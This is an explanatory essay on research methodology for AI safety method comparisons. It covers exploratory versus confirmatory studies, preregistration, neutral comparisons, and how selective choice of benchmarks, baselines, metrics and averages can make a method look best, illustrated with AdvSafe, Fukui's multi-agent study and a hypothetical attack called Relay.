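# Exploratory and Confirmatory Comparisons of AI Safety Methods, and Whether Protocols Written in Advance Would Curb Selective Benchmark Choice

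## Comparing methods, and the difference between exploratory and confirmatory research

A method comparison is a study that runs two or more methods on the same data or the same models to learn which works better, and under what conditions. In AI safety, the methods are ways of finding, explaining or removing harmful behaviour in AI models. Medicine and psychology have long separated studies that look for promising ideas from studies that test them, and a group of biostatisticians has recently proposed the same separation for research on methods. The distinction affects how much a reader should believe a safety paper that reports that one method works better than others.

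A paper might report that its safety method beats three others on all four benchmarks it uses. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. The results table would look the same whether the researchers chose those four benchmarks before running anything or ran eight and reported only the four on which their method won.

*Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) is a real paper with nearly this layout. It presents AdvSafe, which trains reasoning models (models that write out intermediate steps before they answer) on explanations of why particular attacks succeeded. On the default test model, AdvSafe cut the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer from 66.7% to 6.7%, averaged over four benchmarks. The best of five rival methods cut it to 27.4%. Shen and colleagues describe the benchmarks as "diverse and widely adopted",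 which would be true whether they fixed the set in advance or picked it from a longer list afterwards. Nothing suggests that they picked afterwards, but the description alone doesn't rule it out.

### What safety papers compare, and with what

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes red-teaming as adversarial testing that looks for harmful behaviour before a developer releases a model. Researchers compare red-teaming methods to find out which attack gets a model to give the most forbidden answers.

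Interpretability researchers try to explain what a model does from its internal computations, for instance by finding a pattern that tracks whether a request is harmful. They compare methods by judging which explanation is more accurate, or more useful for predicting and changing the model's behaviour.

Safety fine-tuning is further training that makes an already capable model refuse harmful requests or otherwise behave safely. With the better method, the model gives fewer harmful answers and loses little of its general ability.

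A baseline is the existing or simple method that a new method has to beat. The judge is the rule, classifier or language model used to determine whether a response counts as a success for the attacker. Shen and colleagues used Llama Guard, an automated safety classifier. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtained the forbidden answer, according to the judge. Some benchmarks are public, while others are private test sets whose items outsiders, and sometimes the tested developers, cannot see.

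The choice of benchmark can change how methods rank. In the AdvSafe results, DirectRefusal comes second on three of the four benchmarks, but on WildJailbreak ThinkSafe does slightly better, with 20.7% against 21.5% (lower is better). *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on harmless data can appear to make a model either safer or less safe, depending on the benchmark and the judge. One reason is that training on yes-or-no or multiple-choice answers can damage a model's ability to write coherent free text, which leaves a safety benchmark that expects free text with little meaningful output to score.

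### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025), in *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, take their definitions from sciences that use statistics, such as psychology, biology and clinical research. Exploratory research looks for patterns and produces hypotheses, and researchers can adapt their choices to the data. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis, and researchers state the hypothesis and fix the design and analysis before they see results. Lange and colleagues apply these definitions to any study that uses real or simulated data to learn how a method behaves, but not to the invention of the method, which comes earlier and is mostly trial and error. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (2025), the guidelines of the COSEAL research network, makes the same distinction and notes that machine learning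 does not always make it explicit.

Lange and colleagues compare exploratory and confirmatory research in a table they adapted from one on preclinical studies in medicine. More plus signs mean that researchers should give a feature more weight.

| Feature | Exploratory | Confirmatory |
|---|---|---|
| Developing and adapting methods | +++ | + |
| Precise hypotheses and strong evidence | + | +++ |
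| Detailed protocol before the study | + | +++ |
| Reasoning about sample size (real data) | + | +++ |
| Statistical tests or justifications | + | +++ |
| Preregistration | + | +++ |
| Transparent, detailed reporting | +++ | +++ |
| Computational reproducibility | +++ | +++ |
| Neutrality | + | +++ |
| Control of biases | ++ | +++ |
| Generalisability | − | ++ |
| Finding what might work | +++ | + |
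| Weeding out false positives | + | +++ |

The hypothesis has to be precise enough that a test could refute it. "Our method is safer" is too vague because it leaves open what "safer" means and where the claim should hold. A usable version might be that method A lowers the attack success rate by at least five percentage points more than method B, on average, across open-weight models of a stated size, as scored by a named judge.

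A confirmatory study should use different data from the data that suggested the hypothesis. If a team notices on one benchmark that its method does especially well against role-play attacks, it needs to test this on other prompts. Lange and colleagues add that repeating an exploratory study with a new random seed, slightly different settings or another handful of datasets does not make it confirmatory. Researchers have to base the design on the hypothesis and fix it before they start, including how many datasets they need and why. A significance test does not make a study confirmatory either, since anyone can compute one at the end of an exploratory search.

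The last two rows concern false positives, which are methods that look better but aren't, and false negatives, which are good methods that the study misses. Researchers doing exploratory work want few false negatives, because a discarded idea may never be tested again, while later work can catch false positives. Those doing confirmatory work want few false positives, because other people will spend money and effort on the methods that pass.

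Lange and colleagues insist that exploratory and confirmatory research are both necessary, and that good hypotheses mostly come from exploration. Exploration is also valuable in safety work because an attack that gets dangerous instructions out of a deployed model reveals a weakness, no matter how many attempts failed before it. But a long search can undermine the claim that this attack works better than another across models in general.

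Many studies fall between exploratory and confirmatory. Some of the same biostatisticians had earlier compared methods for predicting cancer patients' survival, fixing the datasets, the methods and much else in advance. They still had to make some design choices along the way, and a follow-up study found that such choices could affect the results considerably. Lange and colleagues therefore treat the two as ends of a scale. They place a new method's first evaluation, in the paper that introduces it, on the exploratory side, with few exceptions. AdvSafe's results would belong there even if its authors had chosen every benchmark in advance.

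### Choices, and ways of tying them down

Researcher degrees of freedom are the defensible choices open to whoever designs, runs and analyses a study, such as whether to count a reply as a successful attack if it refuses at first and then gives half the instructions. A choice is data-contingent when it depends on results already seen. Exploratory research relies on such choices, but they cause problems when researchers report a finding as though they had not made them.

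One way this happens is hypothesising after the results are known, or HARKing. A team tries an attack on ten models, sees that it works best on those that reason at length, and writes an introduction predicting that long reasoning makes models vulnerable. This need not be dishonest, since people easily come to believe in hindsight that they expected what they found. Lange and colleagues use the term "pseudo-confirmatory" for findings that are presented as the outcome of confirmatory research when they were not. They suspect from their survey of 115 biostatistics articles that such findings are fairly common.

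A protocol is a written plan of a study's hypotheses, methods, data, settings and analysis, made before the study runs. For the four benchmarks, it could be a dated page naming the benchmarks, the judge, the baselines and the average that will decide the winner. Preregistration means putting a time-stamped protocol where others can later compare it with the paper. For example, researchers could deposit that page on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, before the first run. With a registered report, a journal reviews the protocol and accepts the paper based on it, so the study is published even if the new method loses.

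A multiverse analysis runs and reports many defensible specifications instead of one. A specification is a complete combination of choices, such as model, dataset, judge, prompt and metric. With four benchmarks, three judges and five prompt templates, a team would report all sixty results and show how often its method wins.

A simulation in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) shows how much results can vary with the specification. Vaccaro ran 2,430 specifications to test whether language models show anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. The specifications differed in model family, system prompt, question content, handling of outliers and a few other respects, and the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models from different families that all showed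 human-like anchoring and presented their agreement as a robustness check.

Vaccaro's argument applies only partly to safety papers. Vaccaro considers ordinary machine-learning benchmarking less risky than behavioural experiments on AI agents. Both are easy to rerun, but fixed test sets and standard metrics leave benchmarkers fewer choices. Safety comparisons seem to fall between the two. The items in each benchmark are fixed, but researchers still decide which benchmarks to use, which judge to trust and how to set up the rival methods.

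### Datasets as patients

Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, compare the testing of statistical methods with clinical trials. Datasets correspond to patients, methods to treatments, and the error rate to the clinical endpoint. A method that crashes on a dataset resembles a patient who drops out. Trialists may not remove a patient because the drug failed and then look for a reason to justify the exclusion, but honest researchers sometimes drop datasets in this way.

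It also raises the question of how many patients a trial needs. Boulesteix and colleagues take the case of two classification methods whose error rates differ by 3 percentage points on average, where the difference itself varies from dataset to dataset with a standard deviation of 7 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs 43 datasets. The standard approximation gives the same number:

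n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (7 / 3)² ≈ 43

Here 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power. Most of the comparisons that Boulesteix and colleagues examined used between 2 and 11 datasets.

By the same formula, a comparison on four benchmarks with the same spread could reliably detect only differences of about 10 points or more (2.8 × 7 / √4). The true threshold is somewhat higher, because the approximation understates it for very small samples. Adding prompts to each benchmark would not help much, because the main source of uncertainty is variation between benchmarks. AdvSafe's average lead over DirectRefusal is about 21 points, well above the threshold, and varies between the four benchmarks with a standard deviation of about 6. Chance in the selection of benchmarks is therefore a poor explanation of the result. But the calculation assumes that the benchmarks were chosen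 at random, and that nobody looked at the scores before deciding which ones to count.

This is also where the analogy is weakest. Patients with a disease go to doctors, and a trial can enrol a reasonably representative group of them. There is no register of all relevant datasets, and every way of finding them is selective, so Boulesteix and colleagues advise treating the results as conditional on the source of the data. Lange and colleagues report a stronger objection from the statisticians Strobl and Leisch, who doubt that "which method is best?" is a sensible question when nobody can say what population the datasets represent. A dataset is also less well defined than a patient, because researchers can split, merge or filter it. Testing a method doesn't alter the dataset, so researchers can test every method on the same data. This is a real advantage over most trials, but it also lets researchers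 try everything and report whatever looked best.

The analogy also fits AI safety imperfectly because a safety result depends on both the model and the test set, and either could correspond to the patient. If models are the patients, a new attack tested on forty benchmarks and one model has a sample size of one.

### Neutral comparisons

Trials also try to keep the people who assess a treatment from favouring it. *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences* (Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster, 2013) sets three conditions for a neutral comparison of methods: the article's main purpose must be the comparison, not the introduction of a new method; the authors must be reasonably neutral; and they must choose the evaluation criteria, methods and datasets rationally. The 2017 paper specifies that neutral authors have no preference for any of the methods and, at least as a group,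 have about equal experience with each.

Equal experience with the methods matters as much as having no stake in them. Researchers tend to accept a poor result from a rival method but look for a bug when their own method gives one. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster examined 55 articles on classification methods from 2010 to 2012. Of these, 43 introduced a new method, and none reported that the new method did worse than existing ones. The other 12 compared only existing methods, and 5 of those articles named no clear winner. Authors and journals that shelve failed ideas would produce the same pattern, so the figures do not measure how much the inventors' preferences contributed.

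Researchers seldom have equal experience with all the methods they compare. Specialists in rival methods can address this by writing the comparison together, each running the method they know. This works well enough for software that anyone can run. When results depend heavily on the operator, as in manual red-teaming, the study can't separate the effect of the method from the operator's skill unless the specialists also run the methods they know less well.

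## Deciding whether an AI safety comparison is exploratory or confirmatory

Readers usually have to work out whether a comparison is exploratory or confirmatory, because authors seldom say. Lange and colleagues went through the 2023 issues of two biostatistics journals and found 115 articles with empirical work on methods. No authors called any part of their research exploratory or confirmatory, and only one team stated hypotheses. That team had invented some of the methods it tested and did not explain where the hypotheses came from, so Lange and colleagues don't count its study as confirmatory. Many authors wrote that their results were "as expected". They probably had predictions, but readers can't tell whether authors made an unrecorded prediction before or after seeing the results.

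In 106 of the 115 articles (92%), the authors evaluated a method they proposed in the same article. Both journals ask for new methodology, which pushes the share up, and most of the studies used only simulated data, so the figure doesn't apply directly to AI safety. But in *Position*, Herrmann, Lange and colleagues (2024) make the same complaint about machine learning, where they think most empirical research is exploratory but presented as confirmatory.

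### When inventors test their own method

Lange and colleagues give three reasons why an inventor's first evaluation is almost always exploratory. They apply to AI safety with different force.

One reason to treat a comparison as exploratory is that nobody has tested the method before. Its inventors don't yet know how large an advantage to expect or how much it varies between datasets, so they can't work out how many datasets a confirmatory test needs. This reason is weaker in AI safety than in most fields, because a team with a new attack can try it on a few models in a week, estimate the size and spread of its advantage, and then plan a test on other models.

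The inventors also have a stake in the result and know their own method best, which is fully true of AI safety comparisons too. The success of an attack can depend on the number of attempts and the wording of the prompts, and the success of safety fine-tuning can depend on the training settings. Inventors know which settings matter for their own method and may run rival methods with the default settings from the original code. Herrmann and colleagues cite a 2018 study of language models in which a standard older design did better than more recent ones once the testers had set it up properly.

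The last reason is that inventors may already have used the test data during development. Someone who builds an attack by trying prompts on a model until they work, and then reports the success rate on the same prompts and model, has mostly measured how well the attack fits them. Test data can also influence a design indirectly, since inventors often know a popular benchmark's contents and earlier results before they start. Lange and colleagues cite one survey in which more than 65% of 103 machine-learning papers used three datasets or fewer, and another which found that research communities increasingly rely on the same few datasets. AI safety researchers can partly avoid the problem by testing on models released after the attack was finished, which can't have influenced its design, although the test prompts may still be old ones.

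A first evaluation in AI safety can therefore come closer to a real test than one in biostatistics, but only if the method's inventors run a separate second stage and limit the influence of their stake in the result. A paper that introduces a method can also contain confirmatory findings about other methods. For example, a team with a new defence could register a prediction about two existing defences used as baselines.

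### Questions to put to a paper

The criteria translate into questions, which a reader should ask about each main finding separately:

1. What do the authors claim, and what result would have refuted it?
2. Did they write the claim down before they saw the results, and is there a dated copy?
3. Did any of the test prompts, datasets or models suggest the claim or help to build the method?
4. Which choices did they fix beforehand, among them the models, benchmarks, judge, rivals' settings and analysis?
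5. Did they test enough datasets or models for a claim of this breadth?
6. Who set up the rival methods, and did those people care who won?
7. Where did the authors depart from the plan, and what had they seen by then?

A claim is exploratory if it is vague, has no date, or was tested on the data that suggested it, whatever the answers to the other questions. Those questions are about how strong the test was.

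A hypothetical paper introduces Relay, an attack that spreads a harmful request over several messages. Across five models and three benchmarks, Relay succeeds 71% of the time, compared with 52% for the best of three rival attacks. The authors developed Relay on one of those benchmarks and two of those models. They also notice that its lead is larger on reasoning models and offer an explanation. Both claims are exploratory. No dated record shows that the authors claimed Relay would beat its rivals before they ran the tests, and they used some of the test data to develop it. They formed the claim about reasoning models after seeing the results.

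The authors then write a protocol for a second experiment, with prompts and models they haven't used. They expect the lead to shrink, so they plan for a lead of 7 points and assume it varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points. The approximation that gave 43 datasets for a 3-point difference now gives (2.8 × 10 / 7)² = 16 models. They register the protocol, run the attacks and find a lead of 6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 to 11. This is a confirmatory finding about Relay's average lead on models of that kind. It would be weaker if the inventors had also set up the rivals. It doesn't confirm anything about reasoning models, because the protocol contained no hypothesis about them.

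### What one paper fixed, and when

A real case is harder to classify. *Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026), whose title refers to harm caused by treatment, reports four studies of a safety instruction for groups of AI agents. Ten agents run by the same language model talk for 15 turns in a fictional closed facility, under rising pressure to harm one another. Some or all of them receive a prompt telling them to refuse harmful requests and treat everyone with respect. Fukui compares groups with different shares of instructed agents, so the method being tested is the instruction and the baseline is its absence.

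Fukui scores each conversation by counting keywords and other markers. Private monologue raises both the "collective pathology" score and the "dissociation" score. Sexual content raises the pathology score and lowers the dissociation score, while protective speech does the opposite.

| Part | Runs | What Fukui fixed beforehand | Fitting label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 150 | Design, but no registered hypotheses | Exploratory |
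| Study 2, stage 1 | 480 planned | Design, but no registered hypotheses | Exploratory |
| Study 2, stage 2 | 720 planned | Four hypotheses, the grouping of languages, the scaling of scores | Confirmatory, if tested on these runs alone |
| Study 3, phase 1 | 120 | Hypotheses and design | Confirmatory |
| Study 3, phase 2 | 60 | Hypotheses and design, registered as exploratory | Exploratory |
| Study 4 | 80 | Design, with two later changes of model | Depends on the model |

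In Study 1 the instruction lowered the pathology score in English and raised it in Japanese, which Fukui calls "alignment backfire". Fukui had not expected this, and four hypotheses from a pilot had all failed. Fukui describes the study in the methods section as exploratory and unregistered. But the abstract has the phrase "four preregistered studies", so someone who reads only the abstract will think the most surprising result came from a preregistered study.

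Study 2 extended the comparison to 16 languages. Fukui first ran groups with no instructed agents and groups with ten, analysed them, and registered four hypotheses 17 minutes before starting on groups with three, five and seven. Seventeen minutes is enough to establish the order. The difficulty is with the data. Fukui tested the main hypothesis, that dissociation rises with the share of instructed agents, on all 1,174 runs, including those from before the registration. The precision of a slope depends on how far the observations lie from the average share, which is 0.5 here. With the planned 240 runs at each share, the squared distances add up to:

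Stage 1 (shares 0 and 1): 2 × 240 × 0.5² = 120

Stage 2 (shares 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7): 2 × 240 × 0.2² = 19.2

About 86% of the information about the slope came from runs that Fukui had already analysed, so the reported p-value, below 0.0001, mostly reflects the exploratory result. Registration also doesn't settle what a rise in dissociation means, because dissociation would also rise if the instruction worked and agents therefore said more protective things and fewer sexual ones.

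Another registered hypothesis was that the languages would stay in two groups, eight in which the instruction lowered the pathology score and eight in which it did not. Fukui reports strong support (p = 0.0003). The supplement's average scores for each language allow a rough check on the new runs alone. When the number of instructed agents rose from three to seven, the score moved in the predicted direction in 12 of the 16 languages. The two groups' average changes differed by about 0.21, with a standard error of about 0.22. These averages are much weaker support than the published p-value, though a test on the individual runs might be more precise.

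Study 3 best fits the label "confirmatory". Before collecting data, Fukui registered a prediction that telling agents to address one another by name would reduce pathology in Japanese, and then reported that the pathology score rose instead.

In Study 4, Fukui repeated the comparison on two other language models, GPT-4o-mini and a Qwen model, and switched Qwen models twice. The first switch came when the provider withdrew access to the original model. No result influenced it, so it doesn't affect whether the comparison counts as confirmatory. The second came after a pilot in which the instruction failed to raise protective speech by at least 20% in the replacement, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Fukui then chose Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which met that threshold. Protective speech is part of the pathology score, so this check favoured models in which the instruction would lower that score.

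The Berlin Institute of Health's *DECIDE Guidance for planning and conducting confirmatory preclinical studies and systematic reviews* asks researchers to keep the main outcome, essential methods and model (typically an animal) constant from the exploratory to the confirmatory phase, and to explain any deviation. The purpose of Study 4 was to change the language model, and Fukui documented both substitutions before the main runs, so the study meets the requirement to explain deviations. But the second substitution depended on the pilot data, which narrows the claim to models that pass the pilot. The bias may have been small, because neither model reached the 20% threshold in the main runs. Fukui could have avoided the question by also running the rejected model, which would have taken 40 more runs.

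The label "confirmatory" therefore suits the GPT-4o-mini results better than the Qwen results. In English, the instruction lowered the pathology score by 1.21 standard deviations in GPT-4o-mini (p = 0.012) and by 0.62 in Qwen (p = 0.17). Fukui concludes that the English effect is general across models, but it clearly replicated only in GPT-4o-mini, and chance could explain the Qwen result. Neither model showed the Japanese increase from Study 1, so it would have been safer to treat that study as exploratory.

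### Findings that only look like tests

Exploratory and confirmatory research can both produce pseudo-confirmatory findings. Authors may present exploratory work as a test, or they may plan a test and then spoil it by dropping a dataset or changing the hypothesis. Lange and colleagues also use the term in a slightly different sense, for exploratory studies whose authors recommend a method for use. A safety paper that introduces a defence and advises developers to adopt it would fit this second sense.

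The most prominent result of Study 3, for example, is that the instruction to use names produced the highest dissociation score in the whole project. Fukui writes that no registered hypothesis had anticipated this, but the table of outcomes lists it as hypothesis 6, "supported". In the methods section, hypothesis 6 is a different prediction, about the pathology score of the agents who received the extra instruction, and it failed. A numbering mistake could explain the discrepancy, but a reader of the table would still count an unexpected result as a successful prediction.

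Ordinary vocabulary can have the same effect. Oh (2026) argues in *Position* that "state of the art" implies more than the best average score. Authors usually check only the average, but readers may also assume that the improvement is meaningfully large, that the method wins on most tasks, and that it would still rank first without a few of the datasets.

Oh tested the other assumptions on ten public leaderboards, comparing the top models in pairs. A winner passed if its average lead exceeded 0.2 standard deviations of the differences between tasks, it won more than 60% of the tasks, and reversing the ranking required removing more than 20% of them. The share of pairs in which the winner failed at least one check ranged from 39% on a language-model benchmark to 75% on a time-series benchmark, and it exceeded half on six of the ten leaderboards. None of the ten is a safety benchmark, and many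 of the pairs included models that nobody had called state of the art. Still, the thresholds are lenient and failures are common enough that the phrase "state of the art" should not persuade anyone by itself.

Oh recommends more literal wording, such as "ranks first on this benchmark", along with win rates and effect sizes. That would improve how researchers describe their results, but it wouldn't show how they got them. AdvSafe, the safety training method with the large lead on four benchmarks, easily passes all three of Oh's checks, but its evaluation is still exploratory. A method that won on benchmarks someone picked after seeing the scores could pass them too.

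### A scale, with a label for each part

Lange and colleagues themselves raise the objection that real studies don't divide neatly into exploratory and confirmatory. Their example is a partly planned, partly improvised comparison of survival predictions for cancer patients, which tested whether molecular data, such as gene expression, improve predictions based on clinical data alone. Earlier research had given conflicting answers. The team that ran the comparison reported its significance tests with explicit caution. A simple model with only clinical data was very competitive, and an independent group later corroborated some of the findings in a slightly different set-up.

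This study was partly planned and partly improvised, so neither "exploratory" nor "confirmatory" fits all of it. Lange and colleagues borrow the term "rough confirmatory" for it and recommend that authors label each part of a paper. *General Principles of Preclinical Study Design* gives an example from animal research in which scientists disable a gene in mice. Testing the gene's effect on one trait is confirmatory, while describing whatever else has changed is exploratory.

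This answer works for Fukui's paper, where the parts differ in ways a reader can check, such as the registration date or the runs in a test. It works less well for the cancer study, where planned and improvised choices affected the same result. There the authors can only list which choices they made late and show whether other options would have changed the outcome. A team could also abuse the labels by registering a safe hypothesis and putting an unregistered discovery in the title, so the labels should appear in the abstract as well as the methods section.

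A more radical objection is that a field without strong theory can't do confirmatory research at all, because it has nothing to derive hypotheses from. Lange and colleagues point to large clinical trials, which often test treatments without a strong theory of why they work. The hypotheses come from earlier, smaller trials. AI safety researchers could likewise get theirs from pilots and other people's exploratory papers.

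For some time, most papers will not say whether their comparisons are exploratory or confirmatory. *Planning preclinical confirmatory multicenter trials to strengthen translation* (Drude, Martinez-Gamboa and colleagues, 2022) recommends treating research as exploratory unless its authors explicitly state that it is confirmatory. Lange and colleagues commend this rule for research on methods, and under it all 115 articles in their survey are exploratory. The rule makes researchers responsible for declaring that their work is confirmatory, because they know how it was done, and an honest declaration takes only one sentence.

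The rule will misclassify some work. An evaluator who fixes the test items and scoring, keeps them secret and runs each submitted method once may have done something close to a confirmatory study without using the word. Accepting exploratory work as confirmatory is a worse error, because anyone can write "confirmatory", and the rule would accept Study 1 of Fukui's paper on the basis of the abstract. So the rule is a sensible starting point for unlabelled papers, but a label should count only when a dated protocol supports it.

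### Two reporting statements

For the first experiment on Relay, the invented attack, the authors could write:

> This comparison is exploratory. We developed Relay on one of the three benchmarks and two of the five models, and we were familiar with the other benchmarks. We tried eleven versions of the attack and report the most successful. We also ran two further benchmarks, on which Relay did not lead, and give those results in the appendix. We ran the rival attacks with their published settings and did not tune them. We formed the hypothesis about reasoning models after seeing these results and have not tested it on new data.

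For the second experiment:

> This comparison is confirmatory only for the hypothesis that Relay has a higher average attack success rate than the best of three named rivals on open-weight models of the stated sizes. We registered the protocol before running any attack on the 16 test models. It lists the models, prompts, judge, settings and statistical test, and gives our reason for the number of models. We used none of these models or prompts to develop Relay. Because we invented Relay, two colleagues who had no part in it tuned the rivals, with the same number of trial runs that we allowed ourselves. We departed from the protocol once, when a provider withdrew a model before we had any results from it and we replaced it with the next one on our registered reserve list. All other analyses of these data are exploratory.

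## How choosing benchmarks after seeing results produces a winner

The first of the two statements for Relay, the invented attack, discloses two benchmarks on which Relay did not lead. Leaving out such results can make a method that is no better than its rival look like the winner, and a short calculation shows roughly how easily this happens.

Suppose two equally good methods, A and B, meet on ten independent benchmarks, and one of them always wins. If A's inventors name three benchmarks beforehand, A wins all three with probability (1/2)³, or 1/8. If they run all ten and pick three afterwards, they can show a clean sweep unless A wins fewer than three. There are 1,024 equally likely patterns of wins and losses. A wins no benchmark in 1 of them, exactly one in 10 and exactly two in 45, so the probability of a clean sweep is:

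1 − (1 + 10 + 45) / 1024 = 1 − 56/1024 ≈ 95%

A team with no favourite that wants a clear result is certain to get one, because one of the two methods must win at least five times.

The size of the lead also looks convincing. Suppose the differences between A and B follow a normal distribution around zero, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. Across ten benchmarks, the three largest differences lie on average 1.54, 1.00 and 0.66 standard deviations above zero. Their mean of 1.07 gives A an average lead of about 3.2 points on the selected benchmarks. In a one-sided test at the 5% level that treats the three as a random sample, a lead of only 1.645 × 3/√3 ≈ 2.8 points is significant.

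Results on real benchmarks are correlated. The benchmarks contain similar requests, and researchers often score them with the same judge, so a method that happens to suit the judge gains on all of them. Part of the difference between methods is the same on every benchmark, so the team can't increase that part by picking the best three. If every pair of benchmarks has correlation ρ, the expected lead on the best three shrinks to 3.2 × √(1 − ρ) points.

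| Correlation between benchmarks | Clean sweep, three named beforehand | Clean sweep, three picked afterwards | Average lead on the best three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% | 95% | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 25% | 73% | 2.3 points |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0 |

When benchmarks are correlated, a team gains less by choosing among them after seeing the results. Winning on all three benchmarks without such selection is also weaker evidence if they are similar, because a method that wins on one by luck is likely to win on the others too.

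Reporting more benchmarks helps if the team has a fixed number to pick from. If it reports six of the ten instead of three, the chance of a clean sweep falls to 38% and the average lead to 1.8 points. But a team that reports ten benchmarks out of thirty still gets a lead of about 3.2 points, and the test now requires only 1.6. More generally, Komiyama and Maehara (2018) prove in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* that a team that reports enough datasets, but clearly fewer than half of those it tried, can usually claim a significant improvement where none exists.

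Komiyama and Maehara also tried this with real data. On 66 classification datasets, gradient-boosted trees did better on average than logistic regression, a much simpler method. They then selected the five datasets most favourable to logistic regression, on which it was significantly better by a standard test (p = 0.0026). When they compared those five with five drawn at random from the same 66, a second test detected the bias in 959 of 1,000 trials. A sceptical reader could run the same check on a published paper, but only if it is clear which datasets the authors could have used.

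### Choosing the benchmarks

Choosing datasets after seeing the results can make even a deliberately bad idea look good. The UCR archive is a public collection of datasets for classifying time series, such as heartbeats or hand movements. A simple standard method gives each new series the label of the most similar known one. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) includes a fictional research report about a "novel" measure of similarity called FQT, which is the standard measure applied after discarding the first quarter of every series. The report used real results from 20 selected datasets, and FQT beat the standard measure on all of them, by up to 6.8 percentage points.

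On all 85 datasets then in the archive, FQT reduced the error rate by at least one point on 19 and drew or lost on the other 66. Its losses were generally larger than its wins, and on one medical dataset accuracy fell by 23 points. Reviewers would probably have recognised FQT as a poor idea once they read what it did, but Dau and colleagues argue that many less transparent algorithms are also a little better on a few datasets and a lot worse on most. They list published papers that used 11, 22 or 48 of the archive's datasets without explaining the choice, but they don't accuse anyone of picking favourable ones.

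Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) tested how many serious forecasting methods could pass for the best if the datasets were chosen selectively. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, they ran 13 methods on 13 benchmark datasets and ranked them on every possible subset of a given size. With four datasets, which they describe as typical for the field, 46% of the methods could come first on some subset and 77% could reach the top three. With three datasets, the shares were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still reach the top three.

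One method, Informer, ranked anywhere from first to thirteenth on individual datasets, yet someone could have presented it as the best on a selection of five. These figures don't measure how many authors select datasets this way, but they show that first place on four datasets is weak evidence when the authors could have chosen another four.

Evidence from published papers is harder to interpret. *Bias in Filter Feature Selection Evaluation* (Ebiele, Bendechache and Brennan, 2026) covers 28 papers on methods that select a model's input variables before training. On average, a paper's new method beat every baseline on 78% of the datasets. This win rate was 100% in papers from before 2010, which averaged 3.4 datasets and 2.6 baselines, and 68.5% in papers from the 2020s, which averaged 11 datasets and 7.7 baselines. The numbers of datasets, baselines and new methods together explained 33% of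 the variation in win rates.

Selection would produce this pattern, but so would other things. Beating every baseline gets harder as their number grows. A new method that is exactly as good as its rivals should beat both of two rivals on a third of the datasets and all of seven on an eighth, even without selection. Adding datasets doesn't automatically lower the win rate, so the lower win rates in papers with more datasets are more suspicious. But Ebiele and colleagues point out that improvements were easier to find when the field was young, and early papers also used fewer datasets. The sample is also small and hand-picked, and only 25 of the papers have a win rate. With so few, three irrelevant variables would explain about 12% of the variation by chance, on average.

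### Choosing the baselines, the metric and the average

A team can make its method look better without changing the benchmarks, by choosing which rival methods to compare it with. Ebiele and colleagues describe a dispute over deep-learning models for tabular data. The papers that introduced these models presented them as improvements, but in 2022 Shwartz-Ziv and Armon tested them against tree-based models on the datasets from those same papers, and the tree-based models did better. Ebiele and colleagues add that leaving out a baseline is hard to criticise because authors can nearly always give a reason for it. A safety team could say, for example, that a strong older defence was too slow or that its code no longer ran. Even if both reasons were true, the omission would still make the new defence look better.

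The metric and the way of averaging matter as well. The earlier comparison of survival predictions for cancer patients, which Lange and colleagues called "rough confirmatory", became a test case for this. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, took its results for 13 methods on 18 datasets and varied four choices:

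- Datasets: all 18, or one of eight groups of 8 to 10, such as those with many patients or those with few.
- Metric: one that measures only whether a method puts patients in the right order of risk, or one that also measures whether the predicted probabilities are accurate.
- Missing scores: four ways of filling the gap when a method fails to produce a result.
- Aggregation: the mean score, the median score, the mean rank, or the number of datasets on which a method came first.

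This gives 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 defensible combinations. Eight of the 13 methods came first in at least one combination, and another four came second. The remaining method, the Kaplan-Meier estimate, ignores everything known about the individual patient, and its best rank was third. Ten methods came last or tied for last in at least one combination. Still, a model that used only clinical data came first or second in about half of the combinations, so the ranking was not arbitrary.

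The metric and the datasets affected the ranking of methods most. When Nießl and colleagues used only the metric that considers just the order of risk, the other choices mattered much less. How they filled in missing scores usually made little difference. The aggregation method also tended to matter less than the metric or the datasets, but replacing the mean with the median caused the largest change of any single decision. Rankings varied more when they were based on smaller random groups of datasets.

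An invented example shows how the average can decide the winner. Two attacks have these success rates on four benchmarks:

| | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 | Benchmark 3 | Benchmark 4 | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 90% | 40% | 35% | 52% | 54.25% | 46% |
| Attack B | 50% | 44% | 40% | 55% | 47.25% | 47% |

Attack A leads by 7 points on the mean, but Attack B wins three of the four benchmarks and has the higher median. Either summary could be the right one, depending on whether a developer worries more about one severe weakness or many moderate ones. The problem arises when researchers see the results before deciding which question the comparison was meant to answer.

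Nießl and colleagues warn against generalising from a single comparison. Many of the 13 methods performed about equally well, so small changes could move them several places in the ranking. A method with a large and consistent advantage would be much harder to displace. Ranks don't show the size of the differences, which is one reason to report the differences as well.

### Why nobody has to cheat

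Nießl and colleagues simulated a more ordinary way of choosing benchmarks after seeing results, since no honest researcher would try all 288 combinations and publish the best. For each method in turn, they began with the original study's settings and adjusted one choice at a time, keeping whichever option ranked that method highest. They adjusted the treatment of missing scores first and the datasets last, because they assumed researchers would be less comfortable changing the datasets. Eight of the 13 methods reached the best rank they could get in any combination, and three more came within one place of it. All but two methods needed at most two changes.

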